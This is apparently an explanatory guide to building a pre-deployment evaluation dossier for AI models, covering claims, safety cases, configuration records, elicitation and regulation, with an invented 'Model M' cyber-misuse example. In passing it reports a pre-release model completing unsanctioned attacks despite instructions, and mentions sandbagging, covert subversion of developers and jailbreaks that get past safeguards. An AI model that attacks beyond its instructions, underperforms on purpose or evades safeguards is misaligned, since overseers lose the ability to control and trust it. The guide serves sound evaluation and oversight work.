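# How to assemble a pre-deployment evaluation dossier for an AI model

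## What is a pre-deployment evaluation dossier?

A pre-deployment evaluation dossier is the full internal record of the claims, evidence and plans used to decide whether to release an AI model. It allows someone who did not run the tests, such as a chief executive, a board member or an outside specialist, to judge whether a particular release should go ahead. These readers will not have time to repeat the testing, so the quality of the record limits how well they can judge the release.

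"Dossier" has no standard meaning in AI evaluation. Developers keep much of what a dossier would contain under other names, often in separate files. One team records who might misuse the model, another measures its abilities, a third attacks it, and a fourth plans how to monitor it after release. Even a large collection of these files may not support the decision whether to deploy. tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes a review team that receives three polished documents from a supplier and still cannot tell which model the supplier tested, or whether the results apply to the configuration on offer.

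A configuration is the exact combination of model version, safeguards, tools and settings that a team tests or a developer releases. A safeguard is a measure that limits misuse or harmful behaviour, such as refusal training, a classifier on inputs or outputs, or restricted access. If evaluators test one configuration and customers receive another, even accurate scores in the dossier may have little relevance to the release.

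A dossier is organized around claims, which are statements about the model or its release that evidence can support or defeat. For example, "A novice with this model cannot complete this task while the safeguards are on" qualifies as a claim if the team has set a success criterion, which is the result, fixed before testing, that the claim needs in order to stand. "The model is safe" hardly qualifies, because it is unclear what result would defeat it. For each piece of evidence, the team fills in an evidence card (another working term), a short structured record of what it tested, how, the result, and which claim the result bears on. The dossier should have traceability, meaning that a reader can follow a statement back to the claim, card and raw records behind it, and follow those records forward to the statement.

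### The four inputs

A threat model describes who could use the model to cause which harm, by what steps, and which capabilities they would need. It helps evaluators choose which tests to run and interpret the results. For example, they can't judge whether a score of 40 percent on a set of hacking tasks is high or low until someone has worked out what an attacker needs. But a threat model contains no measurements, and a team could write a persuasive one without ever running the model. The experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, chose the term "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

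The measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A team can repeat a benchmark to compare versions of a model with each other or with human experts. A high score is fairly direct evidence that the model can do the tasks, though the tasks may be a poor stand-in for the real harm. A low score is harder to interpret because the testers may have failed to bring out the ability. Elicitation means using better prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do in a test, and even experienced teams miss some of it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that some evaluations in the first year of its safety policy had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers draw many answers and keep the best one. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Outside readers can't assess that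 risk from a benchmark file that doesn't describe the elicitation.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. One working attack proves that a safeguard can fail in that way. Finding no attacks is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that these testers found none with the time and access they had. That result is close to meaningless without the access conditions, meaning what the evaluators could use: model versions, safeguards on or off, reasoning traces, time, compute and information. The number of successful attacks also doesn't give the rate of harm to expect after release, because red-teamers do not behave like typical customers.

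Unlike the other items in the group, the telemetry plan holds no evidence about the release beforehand, because telemetry is data collected from a system in use, such as classifier alerts, usage counts and incident reports. At most, the plan can establish that the developer has decided what to watch and who will act. It commits someone to act only if it includes triggers, which are monitored values or events that oblige a named person to take a stated action. Telemetry from an earlier model can count as real evidence if the two models and their users are similar enough. A developer's logs cover only its own service. The monitoring methods in the Code's text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, include searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums, where traces of misuse may turn up later.

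### Documents that resemble the dossier

A model card describes a trained model: its version, intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card covers the assembled product, which may include filters, tools and several models. tairc cites OpenAI's card for GPT-5. In that product, a router sent each request to a faster model or a reasoning model, with smaller models in reserve, and the main evaluations covered particular models within it. Developers use these labels loosely. Anthropic's "system card" covers a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to deploy it, so a reader cannot infer the contents from the title. Both kinds of card are public and written by the developer. A dossier can include failed runs, attack transcripts and internal disagreements that a developer would not publish.

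These cards began as voluntary disclosures but now have a legal role in the United States. California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system or model card can fulfil this duty, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives developers a practical reason to keep the evidence behind each sentence they publish.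 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a similar duty in New York from 1 January 2027, which a card will also satisfy.

The official document most similar to the dossier is the Safety and Security Model Report, which developers who sign the EU Code prepare for the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. The Code's text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a signatory to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and to name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The justification must include the safety margin, which is the distance kept between a measured result and the limit to allow for error and change. The signatory must also supply all relevant evaluation results, an account of the elicitation and of the evaluators' access, and at least five random samples of inputs and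 outputs from each relevant evaluation. An evaluation team could use this list as a first inventory for its own dossier.

If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The interim version must contain the reasons for proceeding but not the documentation of the evaluations, so the regulator may have the conclusion three weeks before it sees the evidence. That may be tolerable for a notification to an authority, but a dossier without the evidence would be of little use to the person deciding on the release.

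In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, which the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act itself binds developers whether or not they sign the Code, so those that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. For signatories, the Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

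Enforcement became possible on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the AI Office's powers, which include demanding documents, accessing models and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models. Signatories need not keep their record of key risk decisions in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. But inaccurate answers can lead to fines, and reconstructing a decision months later seems likely to introduce errors.

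A dossier should record the developer's decisions as well as its results, since a reader who sees only results will not know that anyone made these choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives a good guide to what to record. Lena argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories of the Code, who must define and justify their criteria for acceptable risk and explain how they decided to proceed.

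Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much of the same material as a dossier, but a dossier covers one release and has to exist before the release decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, the company uses these reports to set out its threat models, the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and its view of whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models at a given date, and some that it uses only internally. A model can therefore reach customers between two reports, although Anthropic commits to publishing a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

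A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Anthropic's policy recommends something similar, that frontier developers make "a strong argument" that particular catastrophes will not become significantly more likely, but it leaves the form of the argument open. A dossier may contain a safety case, but it should also include the evidence that doesn't fit the argument well.

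| Document | Author | Main reader | Timing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dossier | Developer's evaluation team | Whoever decides on the release | Before the decision, with later updates | Voluntary internal record |
| Model card | Developer | People choosing or reusing a model | Usually at the model's release | Voluntary format; can fulfil SB 53's reporting duty |
| System card | Developer | Customers, researchers and the public | Usually at the product's release | Voluntary format; can fulfil SB 53's reporting duty |
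| EU Model Report | Developer that has signed the Code | AI Office; the public may get a summary | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Voluntary Code; binding duties under the AI Act |
| Risk Report | Anthropic | Company leadership and staff; the public, with redactions | Every three to six months | Voluntary company policy |
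| Safety case | Usually the developer | Whoever must accept the argument | Before the decision it supports | Voluntary form of argument |

### The example: Model M

Model M and all figures about it are invented. Its developer plans to offer it through an API, an interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. The model can use tools to run code and fetch web pages. The developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, and misuse classifiers screen both requests and answers. Because customers never receive the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the developer can log use, change the safeguards and close accounts after release.

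The threat is a person with little technical training who uses Model M to break into the networks of small organisations, such as a dental practice or a local charity. These organisations often have no security staff, so the attacker's lack of skill may be their main protection. The release decision depends on how much of the missing skill Model M would supply with its safeguards in place.

Some frameworks may not cover this case. Cyber offence is one of four risks that signatories of the EU Code must always assess, but the Future of Life Institute's text defines it in terms of "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and a break-in at one charity is neither large-scale nor sophisticated. A further clause, about significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, is a better reason to include the case, since an API can serve many amateurs at once. Anthropic's policy has no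 separate capability threshold for cyberattacks. Model M's developer therefore has to choose this threat and defend the choice, and a dossier on it would not support conclusions about other threats, such as biological weapons.

The developer already has a threat model, benchmark results, red-team findings and a telemetry plan for Model M. Different teams wrote them at different times, and nobody has checked that they describe the same configuration. The evaluation team combines them into the dossier in the order below. The quality gates near the end are checks that the dossier must pass before it moves on, and each gate has someone who can stop the dossier there.

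1. Threat model
2. Claims
3. Configuration and access conditions
4. Success criteria
5. Evidence cards for benchmarks
6. Evidence cards for red-team findings
7. Monitoring plan and triggers
8. Quality gates
9. Release decision

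## In what order should the claims be made?

The evaluation team should write its claims before it collects evidence, starting with the release decision and working down to the tests. A team that starts from its existing results will tend to write claims that those results support. For instance, if it has a good hacking benchmark, it will probably write a claim about that benchmark and may never ask whether a novice could use the model to break into a dental practice's computers. Writing the claims first also shows the team what evidence is missing while there is still time to get it.

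*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is working this way in a pilot assessment inside OpenAI. Apollo named four claims at the outset: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion (covertly working against their developers), that strong tests do not bring subversion out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo also promised to report the questions it could not assess, so readers will be able to compare its findings with the original list.

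The developer of Model M already has benchmark results and red-team findings, so its evaluation team can't follow this order strictly. The team can still ask people who haven't seen the results to draft the claims, and mark on each evidence card whether the test came before the claim. A result that came before the claim may still be good evidence, but a reader has more reason to suspect that someone fitted the claim to it.

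For a misuse threat, the claims should cover, in order, the decision and its scope, the threat, the model's capability without safeguards, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the monitoring. The scope comes first because offering a model to every paying customer needs different evidence from a trial with ten hospitals. The threat determines which capabilities matter. The team can't say how strong the safeguards must be until it knows what the model could do without them, and it can't estimate the remaining risk until it knows how well they work. Monitoring comes last because it has to detect when a claim that the release relies on fails, and the team must first know which claims those are.

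### Why capability comes before safeguards

A low score from a model with its safeguards on doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. Suppose the model solves 4 of 50 hacking tasks, or 8 percent, but refuses 40 of them. It has solved 4 of the 10 tasks it attempted, so the score mostly measures refusal. The model may be incapable of the 40 tasks it refused, or very good at them. An attacker who finds a jailbreak, meaning a wording or method that gets past the safeguards, can use whatever ability the model has.

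The score is also weak evidence that the safeguards work. Benchmark requests are usually explicit, whereas an attacker will disguise theirs. A model could refuse every benchmark task and still help with the same tasks when they are disguised.

Testing the model without safeguards separates its ability from its refusals, and the result determines how strong the safeguards need to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows this order, from capability to safeguards. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

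A team can skip the capability test by assuming the worst case, in which the model can help a novice with the whole attack, and then focus on the safeguards. This takes fewer resources, and it seems reasonable when an earlier model was already close to the limit. But the team should record it in the dossier as an assumption. The drawback is that if someone defeats the safeguards after release, nobody will know how much help the attacker is getting.

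### How a safety case links claims to evidence

A safety case joins the claims into one argument. It starts with the main claim, which the team divides into narrower claims until evidence can settle each one. The team should also give an argument for why the evidence supports each claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the method for both company self-regulation and government regulation, and notes that it is already common in aviation and nuclear power.

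Teams can easily leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) identifies an example in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), where evidence directly follows the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". A sceptical reader would want to know why the tests cover the novel attacks that matter, and why a model that fails to carry out attacks in the tests would also fail in practice. Both answers are further claims that could be false.

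Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram. By 2014, the safety cases for three-quarters of British military aircraft used Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for goals (the claims), strategies (the ways of dividing a claim) and solutions (the evidence). A solution may only refer to data or results and can't be a claim. This rule also helps teams that never draw the diagram, because it keeps them from treating a claim such as "the model behaved safely in testing" as evidence.

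In some early sketches of safety cases, Anthropic thought that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. It doubted that anyone could mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world, and asked instead for a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. For a dossier on one threat, making the argument checkable matters much more than its length.

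A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false even though its evidence is sound. For example, ten skilled testers might spend two weeks trying to get past a classifier and all fail. Even if the record of their attempts is accurate, the claim that novices can't get past the classifier could be false, because someone might publish a working jailbreak next month that novices could simply copy.

The team can correct an error in the evidence, such as a scoring bug, by running the test again, but a defeater is different. Repeating the two weeks of testing would do little to address a jailbreak discovered next month. The team has to find different evidence, narrow the claim (for instance, to jailbreaks known on the day of release) or accept the remaining doubt. Safety engineers call what remains "residual risk", and Feakins and colleagues explain that a named "risk owner" must either accept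 it or spend more on reducing it. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

### The main types of argument

An inability argument holds that the model cannot do the harm even when someone tries hard to make it. The argument has four parts:

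- The threat model includes every route to the harm that is worth worrying about.
- The test tasks are a fair substitute for the steps on those routes.
- The testers' elicitation was good enough to bring out the ability if it was there.
- The model scored below a level that the team had fixed in advance.

A substitute task supports an inability argument better when it is easier than the real step, because a model that fails it will probably fail the step too. Failing a harder task shows very little, so a team that builds a very difficult benchmark may weaken its own argument.

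Inability arguments hold even if an attacker has bypassed every safeguard or stolen the model's weights. But they can stop holding after a release, as people find better prompts and build better tools that bring out abilities the original testers missed. Models will have more dangerous capabilities as they improve, so developers will be able to make this argument for fewer releases.

In a safeguard argument, the team accepts that the model may have the capability but claims that people who want to misuse it will not get enough of it. The team first works out which requests an attacker would need to make at each step. It then measures how often the safeguards stop those requests when someone disguises them. Finally, it estimates what the attacker could do with the answers that get through, and how much time, money and risk of exposure getting them would involve.

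The share of harmful requests that safeguards block can be misleading. Suppose they block 99 percent. An attacker who can keep trying will almost certainly get an answer after several hundred attempts. Suppose also that each blocked request carries a 20 percent chance that the developer closes the account. The chance of getting at least one answer from an account before it closes is then about 5 percent. With ten accounts, it rises to about 39 percent. These figures are invented and assume that attempts are independent. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably do better. The strength of the safeguards therefore depends on how easily a banned customer can open another account, which a test of the classifier alone would not measure.

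The team also has to consider ways around the safeguards, such as theft of the weights or an old version of the service that still runs without the classifier. Many developers use several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layering safeguards so that if one fails, others can prevent harm or alert the company. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If a developer trained the model's refusals and its classifier on the same examples, both may miss the same disguised request.

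Other arguments deal with a model that might cause harm on its own. A control argument is that even if the model tried to do harm, monitoring and other measures would prevent it. *Safety Cases* describes two more. An incentives argument is that, because of how it was trained, the model is pursuing the intended goal. An understanding argument is that researchers can analyse the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, which may become possible as methods for studying the inside of models improve. The threat in Model M's case is a person with bad intentions, so its dossier relies on inability and safeguards arguments.

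### The claims for Model M

The team writes five claims:

- **C0:** This release keeps the threat within the stated limit.
- **C1:** The model without safeguards cannot materially help a novice.
- **C2:** The safeguards block enough misuse.
- **C3:** Monitoring would show in time that C1 or C2 had stopped holding.
- **C4:** The tested configuration represents the released one.

C0 needs C3, C4 and at least one of C1 and C2. One of those two is enough because weak safeguards make little difference to this threat if the model can't help a novice, and novices can't reach whatever ability the model has if the safeguards hold. But evidence for either claim depends on C4, and either claim could stop being true after the release.

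Suppose the team is 70 percent confident of C1, 80 percent confident of C2, and 95 percent confident of each of C3 and C4. If the claims were independent, the chance that at least one of C1 and C2 holds would be 1 − (0.3 × 0.2), or 94 percent. The chance that C0 has all the support it needs would then be 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85 percent.

C1 and C2 are probably not independent, because both assume a novice who works alone and gives up fairly soon. If novices help each other in online forums, both claims could fail together. In the worst case, C1 never holds when C2 fails, so having both claims is no better than having C2 alone, and the 85 percent falls to about 72. A dossier should not present such numbers as measurements, but the possible drop is a reason for the team to look hard for defeaters that threaten C1 and C2 at once.

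Because C1 and C2 are joined by "or", a team may also be tempted to stop testing as soon as one of them looks secure. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, criticise safety cases because a developer need only present one compelling argument, about the model either with or without its safeguards, and then "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that this misreads the practice, because safety evaluation in any safety-critical industry continues after release. That is a fair account of the practice, but the temptation remains. Model M's team should test both claims even if C1 looks sufficient, since otherwise the developer will have no other tested claim to rely on when C1 expires.

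The threat model divides the break-in into four steps. The novice finds a small organisation with a weakness, uses the weakness to get in, reaches the machines that hold valuable records, and then locks the records and collects a payment. Because the attacker has to complete every step, the chances multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unaided novice has a 90 percent chance of finding a target and chances of 5, 20 and 50 percent at the next three steps. The chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.45 percent. If the model made finding a target certain, this would rise only to 0.5 percent. If it raised the chance of getting in from 5 to 50 percent, the total would rise tenfold, to 4.5 percent. The team therefore tests each step separately, because an average score over many hacking tasks could hide a large improvement at the step that had been stopping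 most novices.

Each link therefore gets its own row in the claim register, a working term for the team's table of claims. The register resembles the hazard log used in safety engineering, where an organisation tracks the hazards it must reduce.

| Row | Threat link or condition | Claim | Owner | Evidence needed | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Release decision | The release keeps the threat within the stated limit | Dossier lead | C3, C4 and at least one of C1 and C2 | The threat model has missed a route |
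| C1.1 | Find a weak organisation | No inability claim: novices can already do this | Threat-model lead | Record of what novices manage with ordinary search tools | The model may find so many targets that small chances add up |
| C1.2 | Get in | Without safeguards, the model does not materially raise a novice's chance | Cyber evaluation lead | Benchmark tasks on entry; a trial of novices with and without the model | Better prompts or tools would bring out more ability |
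| C1.3 | Reach the valuable records | Without safeguards, the model does not materially raise a novice's chance | Cyber evaluation lead | Tests with many steps on copies of small office networks | The test networks have defences that real small offices lack |
| C1.4 | Lock the records and collect payment | No inability claim: novices may be able to buy this step | Threat-model lead | Expert review of what criminals sell | None for C1, which does not rely on this link |
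| C2 | Misuse at any link | The safeguards block enough misuse | Safeguards lead | Red-teaming by testers who disguise their requests | A working jailbreak spreads among novices |
| C3 | Change after release | Monitoring would show in time that C1 or C2 had stopped holding | Monitoring lead | Rehearsals with planted misuse, timed until someone responds | Misuse looks like ordinary security work |
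| C4 | Match between test and release | The tested configuration represents the released one | Release engineer | Comparison of versions, prompts, tools and classifier settings | Someone changes a setting after the comparison |

C1 holds only if the claims about getting in and reaching the records both hold, because substantial help at either link would raise a novice's chances. The rows without an inability claim still belong in the register because they show that the team considered those links and decided not to rely on them. The defeater about finding targets could also matter a good deal, since a novice who can try a thousand charities needs only a small chance of success at each.

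In a real register, the owner would be a named person. The owner doesn't have to do all the work, but has to answer each defeater and say when the claim no longer holds. The team should also record whether each defeater is open, answered or accepted, and who accepted it.

C4 matters because a small difference in instructions can change how models behave. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, had groups of three AI agents play 33,924 games in which they had to pool resources to survive, and varied the rule about who was eliminated when the group fell short. For each of the seven models in the study, changing only that rule moved the average death rate by between 22 and 58 percentage points. With one model, naming the player who would bear the loss raised that player's elimination rate from 22 to 81 percent, although the payoffs were identical. A stylised game is poor evidence about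 hacking, but these results are a good reason to treat one changed sentence in a model's standing instructions as a change of configuration until someone has checked.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted too little of the method. Their main objection is that developers start most AI safety cases once the model is finished, and justify its release on the grounds that they could not find anything wrong with it. In industries such as aerospace, engineers develop the case from the start of a design until the product goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe to deploy because of decisions that its engineers made throughout development, and crash and bird-strike tests are one part of the argument.

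Feakins and colleagues also object to the choice of harms. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), define a catastrophe by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask who decides that a known hazard counts only above such a threshold. A single break-in of the kind in Model M's threat model would fall below it. They add that none of the AI safety-case work they list has undergone formal peer review, and suggest that this is because of the field's short timeframes.

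The criticised papers can be partly defended. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment decisions and noted that others could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps throughout a system's life. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, includes development steps and the risk assessment behind a safety case. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge all of this and the rigour of the tests, but consider the treatment of development too thin.

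A defender could also question the comparison with aircraft. Engineers can predict a good deal about a wing from its design, but nobody can reliably predict a language model's abilities from its training plan, so the argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. This seems right, but evidence from earlier stages still matters. If a developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, for example, that is evidence about capability that no later test would supply. Model M's team could add to the rows for C1 whether the developer trained the model on hacking exercises, which would probably take an afternoon to find out.

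Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, makes the more basic objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout development. They add that the complaint is an old one within safety engineering, where people call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". Both sides want evidence to come before the conclusion, but the reply doesn't resolve Greenblatt's worry, because anyone who has to argue that a system is safe has a motive to overlook awkward results. A claim register reduces the problem somewhat by giving defeaters their own column and by allowing C0 to fail.

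### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes applying the method before a model is finished. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

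The documentation would cover how training discourages misbehaviour and how the developer contains the model and monitors it during the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels of this awareness that would block a run. OpenAI also wants a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to conceal it, and recommends storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

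The review process is more relevant to a release dossier. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese reporter 卜 writes that someone who did not draft the safety case would write a "dissent report" that looks for holes in it and independently assesses the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the case against the facts. If someone found a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security vulnerability, the developer would immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

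These are in effect rules for handling defeaters. The dissent report is a search for defeaters before the decision, and the pause plan sets out what happens if one appears later. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment of the finished model, so they would not have governed the release of a product like Model M. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers.

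It is too early to know how well this works, and OpenAI is describing its own conduct. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. Other developers could copy the dissent report without waiting for the results. Model M's team would need a few days from one colleague with no stake in the release, and a rule that the owner of each claim answers every new defeater in writing.

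## Which system was tested, and what could the evaluators reach?

Model M's team can check claim C4, that the tested configuration represents the released one, only if it has an exact record of both. The model's name is not enough, because a developer may use one name for several checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), and the same checkpoint can score very differently depending on the software and settings around it. Every result in the dossier should therefore identify the configuration tested.

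### Two scores for one model

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model had two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model has to work out. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

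The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, with 62.7 percent in the Standard harness at "max" and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter at "high". At "max", the Provider Adapter score was 98.6 percent.

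News reports soon stopped mentioning the harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9 percent and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With both models in the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points instead of 92.

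Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is usually more relevant to a release decision, because customers will have those features, including any who want to misuse the model.

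### What the configuration record contains

The record needs at least eight fields. The right-hand column gives invented examples of how Model M's team might fill them in for its capability tests.

| Field | What to record | Model M's capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An exact identifier, ideally a hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does) | A copy of checkpoint 7 that the developer trained to stop refusing |
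| System prompt | The full text of the model's standing instructions | Version 3 |
| Safeguards | Each safeguard separately, on or off | Both classifiers off; refusals removed by training |
| Tools | Names, versions and permissions | Running code; fetching pages inside the test network |
| Network reach | What the model could connect to, and who verified it | Copies of small office networks; no internet |
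| Token and time budget | The limits on each attempt, and how often attempts hit them | 5 million tokens or 8 hours |
| Number of attempts | How many per task, and how the team combined them | 10 per task; one success counts as solving it |
| Elicitation method | Harness, prompts, fine-tuning and days of work | The developer's own harness; two weeks of work on prompts |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a token budget limits how much work it can do, and a tight budget can make a capable model look incapable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every run it completed, but the median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A 24-hour limit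 would have turned at least half of those successes into failures. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, so the same limit would also have made a difference in speed look like a difference in ability.

The number of attempts has a similar effect. A model that solves a task in 10 percent of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65 percent of the time. A benchmark file could list either figure as "the score", but the second is more relevant when an attacker can try again.

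The record should list safeguards separately because switching one off may leave others on. For instance, a model without its classifiers may still refuse requests because of its training. The team also has to say how it produced any version that doesn't refuse, since further training changes the model's weights and could change its abilities slightly.

### Under-elicitation

Under-elicitation is a failure to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI found a clear case in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored surprisingly low on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept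 the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

OpenAI had good reason to look for the problem, because the low score made its model look bad. A team that tests for dangerous capabilities has the opposite incentive, since a low score allows the release to go ahead. Faults of this kind probably go uncorrected for longer when everyone is happy with the result.

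Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage, and the tools and software that the developer expects people to use with the model.

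For Model M, the first of these could mislead a team into thinking clumsy prompts are good enough for the test, because the attacker is a novice. Novices can copy prompts and download tools that experts have published, so the team should match the best attack tools a novice could plausibly get, including some that may appear in the months after the release.

Testers also have to find out why a model failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of large developers' practices, recommends separating failures of capability from safety refusals. Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results. Someone has to read a sample of the failed attempts to identify the refusals and crashes.

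A team can never show that its elicitation was complete. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI stressed that its Zero Energy results showed the models' minimum capabilities. Recording the score after each round of elicitation helps a team judge whether to continue. If three rounds give 10, 18 and 19 percent, a fourth would probably add little, but if they give 10, 18 and 27 percent, the team has stopped too early.

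Dangerous-capability tests need a version of the model with few or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide its ability. Under the Code, evaluation teams should, where appropriate, get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual refusals. Such a version is dangerous to keep, so the Code also calls for security measures that match the risk.

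Results from these tests should be labeled with the configuration tested. In September 2026, AISI reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The model completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). This is good evidence of what the model tends to do without the classifiers, but it doesn't estimate how often the released product would do the same, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks. Someone who cites the 29.2 percent without the configuration could mistake it for the product's rate or dismiss it because the product has safeguards.

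### Why someone has to verify the network

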